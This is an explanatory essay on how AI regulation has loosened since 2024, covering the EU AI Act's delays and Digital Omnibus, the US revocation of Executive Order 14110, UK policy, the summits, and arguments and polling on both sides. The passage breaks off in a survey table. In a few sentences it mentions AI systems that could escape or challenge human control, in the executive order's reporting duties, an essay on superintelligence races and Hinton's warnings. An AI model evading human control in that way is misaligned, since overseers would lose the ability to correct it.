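# The loosening of AI regulation since 2024: EU delays, UK sandboxes, US federal rollbacks and the changed agenda of the AI summits

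## The rules and summits of 2023 and 2024, and what counts as loosening

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and international agreements that govern how companies and public authorities develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. Between October 2023 and August 2024, the US president signed a wide-ranging order on AI safety, the UK government convened the first international summit on the subject, and the European Union brought into force the AI Act, a general law that binds companies across its member states. From January 2025, some governments cancelled or postponed duties on AI companies, some renamed their safety bodies and gave them new tasks, and the hosts of later summits shifted the agenda towards growth and adoption.

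Loosening means a change that removes, narrows, delays or suspends a binding duty, or that reduces the work of a public body that checks AI safety. Identifying such a change requires a starting point, and in 2024 the starting points differed widely. The EU had a detailed statute, most of which did not yet apply. The US had a presidential order, and the UK had a set of principles without legal force of their own.

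### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published a first draft of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes that lawmakers wanted to cover harms to health, safety and fundamental rights that existing law missed, and to keep member states from passing diverging rules that would split the European market. She describes the Act as essentially a product safety law, which requires AI systems to be safe before they are sold and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems.

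The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. The top level consists of practices that the law bans. There were eight of these in 2024, several with exceptions, and they included social scoring, harmful manipulation, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and marking synthetic images, audio, video and text. Everything else faces no new requirements.

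Most of the later argument concerns high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can fall into this class. The first applies to a system that is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I to the Act, and that product must also already need an assessment by an outside body before sale. These laws cover products from toys and lifts to medical devices. The second applies to systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit.

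A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Recruitment software that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for this exception, but software that profiles applicants never does. A company that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before sale and must still register the system.

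Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, give instructions to the organisations that deploy the system, allow human oversight, and make the system adequately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Public authorities, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Because these requirements are broad, the drafters relied on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that spell out how to comply. If a company follows them, its product is legally presumed to meet the law. These standards did not yet exist in 2024.

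Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include these duties; lawmakers added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to affect the whole EU market or society at large, the developer must also evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise the rest. The heaviest fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as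 Smuha notes.

Lawmakers staggered the Act's start dates. Under the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, as did a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Most remaining rules, including those for the high-risk uses in Annex III, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2027. The Commission's updated timeline lists later dates for the high-risk rules, 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies had therefore not yet had to obey the high-risk rules, the most detailed in the Act, when the EU reopened them.

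### The American order, the British principles and the Bletchley summit

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), it gave more than 100 specific tasks to over 50 federal entities, under eight principles that ranged from safety and competition to workers, civil rights and privacy. Most of the order directed government, but the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also set requirements for companies. The strictest relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of models that could seriously help someone to build biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or escape human control had to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights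 (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their red-team tests (structured attempts to find flaws). Until officials set a better threshold, this duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and size. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing, but the order did not require any model to pass a test before release. The order was easy to undo, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* confirms.

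Britain chose to pass no general AI law. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) asked existing regulators, such as the data protection and competition authorities, to apply five non-statutory principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers argued that acting before anyone understood the risks would do harm, but they expected every country to need some mandatory measures eventually and made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable models. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *United Kingdom* (2024), read this as a hint that regulation was inevitable. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 then promised a bill for those developers. Delaying the bill is not loosening in the strict sense, because the promise placed no obligations on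 companies, but it leaves the UK with fewer rules than its government had led people to expect.

The UK also hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that both the United States and China had joined the declaration. In it, governments acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm and resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

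A smaller group met on the second day, without China: ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that new frontier models need testing for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and that governments should build the capacity to ensure this happens. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose, and the US set up its own. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the US replaced its institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observed that by the New Delhi meeting "impact" had replaced "safety" in the title.

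### Forms of loosening

Postponing a duty changes when it takes effect, not what it requires. The duty applies from the new date unless lawmakers move that date again. Until then, the delay harms people such as job applicants rejected by badly tested software. If the duty has never applied, as with the EU's high-risk rules, a delay withholds a protection people were about to get but leaves their existing protections intact.

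Narrowing a duty is less visible than delaying it and lasts longer. For example, under the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, AI that solely assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A system that leaves the high-risk class this way has no set date for returning to it. The amount of protection lost depends on how many systems leave the class, which is hard to count.

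Repeal removes the duty altogether, and how easily a government can do it depends on the legal instrument. Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature. Even amending the AI Act required a Commission proposal, published in November 2025, a negotiated deal, and a vote in Parliament, which took place on 16 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July.

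A government can also suspend a rule for a trial, usually called a sandbox, but the term covers two different arrangements. In an advisory sandbox, regulators guide firms that are testing a product, and every existing rule still applies. In a statutory sandbox, the law modifies or suspends specific requirements for participants, under supervision and for a limited time. Only the statutory kind counts as loosening, and it applies to few firms. The sandboxes in the 2024 AI Act don't fit neatly into either category, because participants who follow the regulator's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines but remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

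A higher level of government can remove many duties at once by overriding a lower one's laws, which American lawyers call preemption when federal law displaces state law. Whether this loosens regulation depends on what replaces those laws. The EU's AI Act bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it allows them, but it also raised the common standard. If the US barred state rules without setting federal ones, it would leave a gap. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws. Such an order cannot itself void a state statute, which requires a court or Congress.

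When a government changes a public body's task, companies' duties stay the same, but officials may learn less about the models that companies release. The change counts as loosening if the body does less checking than before. A new name alone is little evidence either way.

A change in the summits' agenda has the least legal effect. The Bletchley Declaration was not legally binding, so dropping its themes from a later declaration releases nobody from a duty and, strictly speaking, falls outside the definition of loosening. It can still matter politically, because governments and companies made voluntary commitments at these meetings, and those commitments are easier to forget if a host stops asking about them.

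### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit; UK launches its AI Safety Institute |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| 6 February 2024 | UK government confirms its non-statutory principles |
| May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
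| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 February 2025 | First AI Act bans apply |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris; UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | CAISI replaces the US AI Safety Institute |
| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, 99–1 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final EU code of practice for general-purpose models appears |
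| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| 20 March 2026 | White House asks Congress to preempt state rules on AI development |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU transparency rules apply; enforcement begins for general-purpose models |
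| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material applies |

Observers interpret these events in three ways. Some think the rules of 2023 and 2024 were too heavy or came too early, and that people need lighter rules to build and use AI. Others think governments are withdrawing protections from the public as the risks grow, under pressure from industry and from rivalry with other countries. A third group thinks governments are mostly rescheduling and redirecting their rules, by delaying some duties and adding others elsewhere, so "loosening" is the wrong word for much of what has happened.

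## The case for lighter rules

The people who think the rules of 2023 and 2024 were too heavy or too early include ministers, economists, lawyers and free-market researchers. Most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. AI can bring large gains to the economy and to public services.
2. Rules written before the technology has settled impose fixed costs, which fall hardest on small firms.
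3. Existing law already covers most of the harm that AI can do.
4. A country that regulates alone loses investment to others.

They conclude that governments should delay, simplify or drop their AI-specific rules. Evidence can at least partly test each of the four premises, but it can't settle the conclusion, which also depends on how much risk to the public a government will accept in return for faster growth.

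### The size of the gains

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at ministers' request. He estimates that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. His more modest examples include assistants that take over repetitive work, freeing up to 20 percent of an employee's time, and drafting tools that cut the time needed to produce structured reports by 20 to 80 percent.

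His central argument is that investing in AI now is an "asymmetric bet". Nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but he thinks holding back would be the worse mistake. A country that invests will still benefit from today's systems and better infrastructure if progress slows, while one that holds back will see others decide the future of science and work if progress continues.

The Trump administration makes the same point in terms of rivalry. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and compares the competition with the space race. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. Vice President JD Vance had taken this line at the Paris summit in February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity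 rather than AI safety, and likened the technology to the steam engine (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) notes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

The £400 billion figure is a forecast of what adoption might bring. Economists will be able to check it, but it doesn't measure how much of that gain regulation prevents. Clifford's bet is also about investment and preparation, so anyone who extends it to regulation has to show that AI rules substantially reduce one or the other. Clifford treats regulation as one factor among many. Only eight of his 50 recommendations come under regulation, safety and assurance, and one of those eight is for the government to expand the AI Safety Institute.

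### Early rules and fixed costs

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known European version of the argument in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), written for the European Commission. Draghi found that the tech sector largely explains Europe's slower productivity growth. Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the 'Brussels Effect'* (2024) highlights his finding that, without that sector, the gap in productivity growth between the EU and the US shrinks to 0.2 percentage points. He blamed regulation for part of the problem, writing that the EU has around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

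Draghi objects partly to how the EU regulates. Many of its laws are precautionary, meaning that they restrict companies in advance to prevent harm that might come later. His example, which Tech Policy Press' *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report* also discusses, was the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some leading models had already passed that threshold when he wrote. In a line quoted by Legal Dive, he argues that so many rules leave only larger companies, "which are often non-EU", able to bear the cost of complying.

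These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A count of laws doesn't measure their cost, and 270 regulators across 27 member states is about ten per country. The computing threshold shows how quickly a technical rule can become outdated, but it has little bearing on small firms, because few of them train models that large.

A fixed compliance cost is higher per employee in a small firm. If the paperwork for one AI product costs €100,000 whatever the company's size, that comes to €10,000 per employee in a firm of ten and €100 in a firm of a thousand. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), a King's College London paper on British regulation in general, cites survey figures that fit this pattern, with the smallest firms spending around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. According to Lawfare, more than half of small and medium-sized companies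 in Europe name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge, though neither figure separates AI rules from other regulation.

Vance applied the same reasoning to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He said that small firms must choose between endless legal costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some avoid the choice by blocking European users. He added that the companies asking for strict regulation are often established ones, so politicians should ask whether a proposed safety rule would serve the public or the incumbent. That question is fair, and it applies equally when an incumbent asks for a delay.

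If small firms bear the heaviest costs, governments could exempt them and keep the rules for everyone else. *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, rejects this option. It argues that the AI Act should treat all firms alike, and that lawmakers who find a rule too onerous for small businesses should drop it for large ones too. ITIF's position goes further than the fixed-cost premise, which supports relief only for firms that can't spread the cost.

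The case for lighter rules also rests on timing. The White House argues in its plan that AI "is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The history of the AI Act gives this some support, since lawmakers had to add the duties for general-purpose models partway through. Markeviciute (2025) reported that Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules and deeper reform of the GDPR at a Brussels conference in September 2025. He wanted the pause to last "until we better understand the drawbacks". Critics in Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, objected that he meant the drawbacks of the regulation, not the known problems of using high-risk AI in areas such as health care. Their objection exposes a difficulty in waiting for evidence, because companies discover the costs of a rule soon after it applies, but officials may never learn what harm a system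 did if nobody has to test it or keep records of it.

### Why rules accumulate

Kingman and Vadera explain how a country ends up with too many rules even when each seemed reasonable. Governments face constant pressure to regulate, and a new rule is often the easiest response to an event or a perceived risk. Businesses, consumers and public services bear the costs, so these never appear in the budget of the department that made the rule. Officials therefore treat regulation as nearly free. The number of British regulators has grown by more than 30 percent since 2000. Between 2000 and 2020, the number of words in force in Acts of Parliament rose by about 80 percent, to 52.5 million.

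Their proposals are meant to change these incentives. They want ministers to measure the cost of following a rule as well as the cost of proving compliance, and to keep the total at or below its July 2024 level. A new body at the centre of government would challenge proposals from the start. Officials would review major measures within five years, and the most expensive rules would be reviewed after ten years to decide whether they should continue. They also propose cutting regulators' staff and creating an Innovation Office to supervise trials of new products under modified rules.

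Word counts show that the law has grown, but not whether the additions were worth their cost. Kingman and Vadera accept that good regulation can help economic growth, but argue that British governments have no reliable way of telling good rules from bad ones. This part of the case is the easiest to test, because a government could publish the cost figures they ask for and compare them with the benefits.

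### Relying on existing law

If a company uses software to reject job applicants because of their race, discrimination law applies whether or not the country has an AI law. Britain relies on existing regulators for this reason, and Clifford Chance's *Unpacking the UK AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the 2025 plan keeps this approach. If existing law already covers such harms, a general AI law would mostly duplicate it. Draghi saw similar duplication in the EU, and IAPP's *A View from Brussels* quotes his recommendation that lawmakers remove the overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act.

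The premise is partly legal and partly empirical. The legal question is whether a statute covers each harm that AI causes, and the empirical one is whether anyone enforces those statutes against AI companies. Clifford has doubts about enforcement. He writes that regulators need money to build up their AI capabilities, and that some of the gaps need urgent attention. He also asks the government to clarify quickly how it will regulate frontier models, which suggests that he doesn't think current law deals with them adequately.

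Several of the texts that rely on existing law as the safeguard also propose weakening it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces American consumer protection law, and the White House plan calls for a review of all investigations the commission began under Biden, so that they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". In Britain, the government's proposed AI Growth Lab would relax existing rules for participating companies. A government can defend either step on its merits, but each makes it harder to argue that existing law will catch the harms.

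### Losing investment to other countries

Vance told the Paris summit that America leads in AI because it preserved an "open regulatory environment". He cited a forecast of about $700 billion in worldwide AI spending in 2028 and said that more than half would probably go to the United States. Clifford likewise calls Britain's light approach a strength compared with more regulated jurisdictions. The White House applies the same reasoning to American states. Under its plan, federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules before awarding AI funding, and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. The plan makes an exception for "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

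Investment flows disproportionately to the United States, but that alone doesn't show that regulation is the reason. America also has the chip designers and the leading AI developers, as Vance pointed out in the same speech. One objection to Draghi's diagnosis, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes, is that Europe had little technology regulation before 2010. If European companies were already falling behind by then, later rules can explain only part of the gap. Tech Policy Press adds that differences in language, politics and culture between member states make it harder for a company to expand across the continent. It says Draghi left the cultural differences out. A proper test of regulation's effect would compare investment before and after a rule took effect in otherwise similar places.

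Vance gave other governments another reason to regulate lightly. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. A country might loosen its rules to avoid a dispute with Washington, even if those rules had not deterred investors.

Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, observes that the European Commission appears to have accepted the competitiveness argument and now focuses more on developing digital technology than on protecting people from its potential harms. Many supporters of lighter rules still found the result disappointing.

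### Those who think the loosening too small

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's main high-risk deadlines by twelve to sixteen months. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, calls the EU's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She argues that the Act's problems lie in its design and that new dates don't fix them.

She gives several examples. The standards bodies still haven't finished the harmonised standards, which must serve fields as different as health care, policing and education, so a version that works in one may mean little in another. Some products need assessment under both the AI Act and other EU laws. The Omnibus lets one assessor do both, but few assessors have the expertise. Only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, although the figure, 10<sup>25</sup>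 computing operations, looks precise. It also remains unclear how national and European authorities will divide the work.

Raposo does praise the Omnibus's ban on AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it. But she does not think complicated rules protect people better. When rules are hard to apply, authorities apply them inconsistently, and companies with enough lawyers, money and time cope best. Much of this is a complaint about unclear rules, which someone who wants strong protection could share. Her prediction about the standards can also soon be checked. If companies have usable ones well before December 2027, the delay will have solved at least one of the problems she lists.

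Free-market researchers go further. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) blames Europe's lag in technology largely on overregulation and a risk-averse culture, and its subtitle accuses the EU of "re-regulating" while deregulating. Its counts of laws and regulators closely match Draghi's, so they add little independent evidence. *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough*, from ECIPE, another Brussels think tank, dismisses changes to the GDPR and the AI Act as "tinkering at the edges" that will not rescue European competitiveness. That view is in tension with the rest of the case, because if fixing the AI Act would do so little for growth, the Act may not have been the main obstacle.

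### Trust, liability and clear rules

Opponents reply that the absence of clear rules also slows adoption. A hospital may hesitate to buy diagnostic software if it can't tell who will pay when the software misses a tumour, and patients may refuse a tool they don't trust. Supporters of lighter rules concede much of this. The White House plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck for AI. The causes it lists include a complex regulatory landscape, distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards".

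Clifford makes a similar concession when he writes that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. His example is copyright. He complains that uncertainty about whether developers may train models on protected works is holding back both AI and the creative industries in Britain, and says the EU has moved ahead with an approach that supports innovation while giving rights holders some control. Here the more heavily regulated jurisdiction had the advantage because its rule was clearer.

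Surveys don't easily show whether strict rules or unclear ones hold businesses back. ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab* cites a 2025 government review in which 60 percent of British businesses were reluctant to adopt AI because of policy and regulatory hurdles. A "hurdle" could be a rule that forbids something or one that nobody understands, so the figure isn't clear support for lighter rules. Camden Woollven of GRC International Group, a compliance company, told ITPro that most businesses would value the Growth Lab for "quicker clarity on what will pass scrutiny".

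Supporters of lighter rules reasonably answer that clarity does not require many rules, and that too many can destroy it. Kingman and Vadera point to Open Banking, a British scheme that required the largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with authorised competitors. Regulators set common technical interfaces and left companies to decide which products to build. The scheme had about 17 million users by April 2026. For AI, the White House wants federal officials to work with companies and researchers on national standards for particular fields, such as health care and energy.

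This answer works for simplification but much less well for postponement. A delay doesn't make it clearer how to comply with the AI Act, and Raposo writes that the Omnibus gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". The EU has also offered companies little on liability. Participants in its sandboxes remain liable for damage, and Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer on those terms. Clifford suggested a bolder arrangement for Britain, in which a central body could license trials that override sector rules and would take on the liability itself. That would remove an obstacle for companies, but the public would bear the financial risk if a trial went wrong.

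## The case that protections are being withdrawn

Opponents of lighter rules also care about liability, but they approach it from the point of view of the person harmed. Most of them work for digital-rights groups, trade unions, consumer organisations or research institutes. They argue that people subject to automated decisions are losing rights that governments had promised them, and that a few large technology companies gain most from this. In their view, politicians now treat accountability as an obstacle to innovation. They also think governments loosen their rules because other governments do, which leaves every country with weaker rules than governments would choose together.

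### Rights that people were promised

*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, uses the AI Liability Directive as its main example of a withdrawn protection. The directive would have helped people after an AI system had harmed them, whereas the AI Act sets conditions that a system must meet before sale. Someone who sues over a faulty decision usually has to prove what caused the damage, which is hard when the cause lies inside software that only the company can inspect. The directive would have introduced a presumption of causality, so victims would not have carried the whole burden of proof.

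The European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in its 2025 work programme. Csernatoni writes that victims now face "risks without rights", and she sees gaps in protection against discrimination, breaches of personal rights and purely financial loss. She also reports objections to the directive, including that it fitted badly with existing EU and national liability law. Because the directive never became law, nobody lost a claim they could already bring in court.

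In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, 127 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Joint statement* against it. They warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Their most specific complaint about AI concerned the public database of high-risk systems. Under the plan, a company that decided its system was not high-risk would no longer have had to register it. The signatories objected that companies could exempt themselves in secret, which would leave regulators unable to challenge exemptions they didn't know about.

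EDRi's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* responded to leaked drafts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both later restored the registration requirement. About 40 groups welcomed this in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, written before the final negotiations in 2026, but still called for the whole Omnibus to be rejected. They complained that companies would no longer have to register their reasons for claiming an exemption, and that equality and human rights bodies would find it harder to get documents directly from companies.

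They also objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment. The Commission proposed removing safeguards without formally estimating what the public would lose, which is the reverse of Kingman and Vadera's complaint about British rule-making.

### Large companies and the language of innovation

*AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, argues that Big Tech will gain from looser rules while the public bears the risks. Its American example is Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, which set clear timelines for challenging those laws but no deadline for a federal replacement. Its European example is a proposal to let companies train AI on personal data. Csernatoni adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider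 holds 2 percent.

Market share doesn't show which companies gain from a particular change. Permission to train on personal data is worth most to companies that already hold a lot of it, so the argument is strong there. It is weaker for the delay to the high-risk rules, which also helps small developers of recruitment or credit software. The EU did not postpone the duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, including some of the largest American ones.

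The AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes how regulation came to be seen as a barrier. In 2023, AI companies told lawmakers that they wanted rules, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later he was lobbying against SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers of advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill could hurt the state's "innovation economy", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AI Now says the fight "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation".

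This history suggests that a company's general support for regulation doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a specific duty. It doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can favour regulation and still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill.

Csernatoni calls the choice between regulation and innovation false. She argues that the United States and China lead because of state-backed investment and access to computing power, and that Europe suffers more from fragmented markets and cautious investors than from its rules. But she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors. If so, a government may feel pressure to loosen even a rule that costs companies little.

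Opponents of loosening disagree about how much protection the 2023 arrangements offered. AI Now argues that talk of existential risk distracted from existing harms, and that the British and American safety institutes developed many of their standards with the industry. The Böll Foundation, by contrast, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that future systems could challenge human control. A cut to a safety institute would therefore worry some of these critics much more than others.

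### A race to the bottom

The Böll Foundation complains that the US and the EU are competing for AI investment instead of working together on the risks. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, predicted that America's retreat from safeguards would "pile pressure on Europe". Both are describing a race to the bottom, which a simple game can illustrate.

Suppose countries A and B each choose between strict and light AI rules. Strict rules protect a country's residents, which is worth 4 points to that country. If only one country has light rules, investment worth 6 points moves there from the other. If their rules match, no investment moves. The numbers are illustrative. A's score comes first in each cell.

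| | B keeps strict rules | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strict rules | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| A loosens | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps its strict rules, A scores 4 by doing the same and 6 by loosening. If B loosens, A scores 0 by loosening too and −2 by staying strict, because it keeps 4 points of protection but loses 6 points of investment. Whatever B does, A does better by loosening. B faces the same choice, so both loosen and score 0, although both would have scored 4 by staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries could promise each other to stay strict, but each would gain by breaking the promise, so the agreement would need enforcement.

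The result holds only if the investment that moves is worth more than the protection. If only 3 points of investment moved, A would score 4 by staying strict and 3 by loosening against a strict B. Against a light B, it would score 1 by staying strict and 0 by loosening. Both countries would then keep strict rules without a treaty.

The game also assumes that loosening only moves investment from one country to the other, while supporters of lighter rules think it creates new investment as well. If loosening by both countries produced extra growth worth more than 4 points to each, both would be right to loosen, and there would be no race to the bottom.

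Companies cannot easily escape the AI Act by moving, because it covers systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. They can still keep a product out of the EU, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe. Under the "Brussels effect", companies adopt the strictest country's standard everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several, but the three researchers doubt that this will happen with AI soon. They expect governments to keep separate rules on the issues they care about most and to cooperate where they benefit from it.

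Some legal scholars doubt that competition between governments weakens rules at all. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, made this case about pollution rules in American states. He used a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which communities compete for investment through taxes and pollution limits. The model assumes that investment can move freely, workers can't move, and no pollution crosses a border. More investment raises wages, so each community relaxes its limit until a further gain in wages wouldn't make up for the dirtier air. In the model, each community therefore ends up with the limit that suits its residents best, and competition does no harm.

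Revesz accepts that his result changes under other assumptions. If a community taxes investment at more than the cost of the services that investment uses, it has a reason to attract too much investment and will allow too much pollution. Under other assumptions, it sets limits that are too strict. He also warns that if states have to adopt the same pollution rules, they may compete by weakening worker safety instead. His model probably fits AI less well than local pollution, because software can cause harm across borders and governments want AI companies partly for national power. But he is right that people who claim there is a race to the bottom need to show why competition produces bad rules for AI.

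Cross-border harm can also make cooperation easier. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, considers two rivals deciding whether to build superintelligent AI. If only one builds it, that side gains as much as the other loses, unless the builder loses control of the system, which is a disaster for both. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the gain is greater than the chance of disaster times the loss. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must be below 10 percent.

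The same reasoning applies to the two countries above. Suppose that light rules in either country, or in both, create a shared risk that lowers each country's score by 3 points. Loosening alone now scores 3, which is worse than the 4 from staying strict together. If B has already loosened, though, A still does better by loosening (−3) than by staying strict (−5). This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do so. Governments in this position mainly need a way to check on each other. This version may fit rules for frontier models better than rules for hiring and credit software, because that software mostly harms people in the country where it is used.

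Several governments have loosened their AI rules since 2024, but that alone doesn't show that they were racing each other to deregulate. Draghi was worried about American competition when he published his criticism of EU technology law in September 2024, but he can't have been reacting to Trump's deregulation, because Biden's executive order on AI was still in force.

### Public opinion

Opponents of loosening also argue that it goes against what the public wants. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) contrasts Labour's promise of binding rules with the government's later, lighter approach. In polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Parker works, 89 percent of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound.

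Supporters of lighter rules can reply that people like rules in the abstract but aren't shown the drawbacks. That is a fair criticism of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), whose main questions about regulation mention no drawbacks. It applies less to three other American surveys. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup question that mentions slower development, and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports one about losing America's lead. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents read arguments on both sides before answering.

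| Survey | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, June–July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%; right amount 22%; too much 8% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, November 2024 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes, up from 62% in the previous survey |
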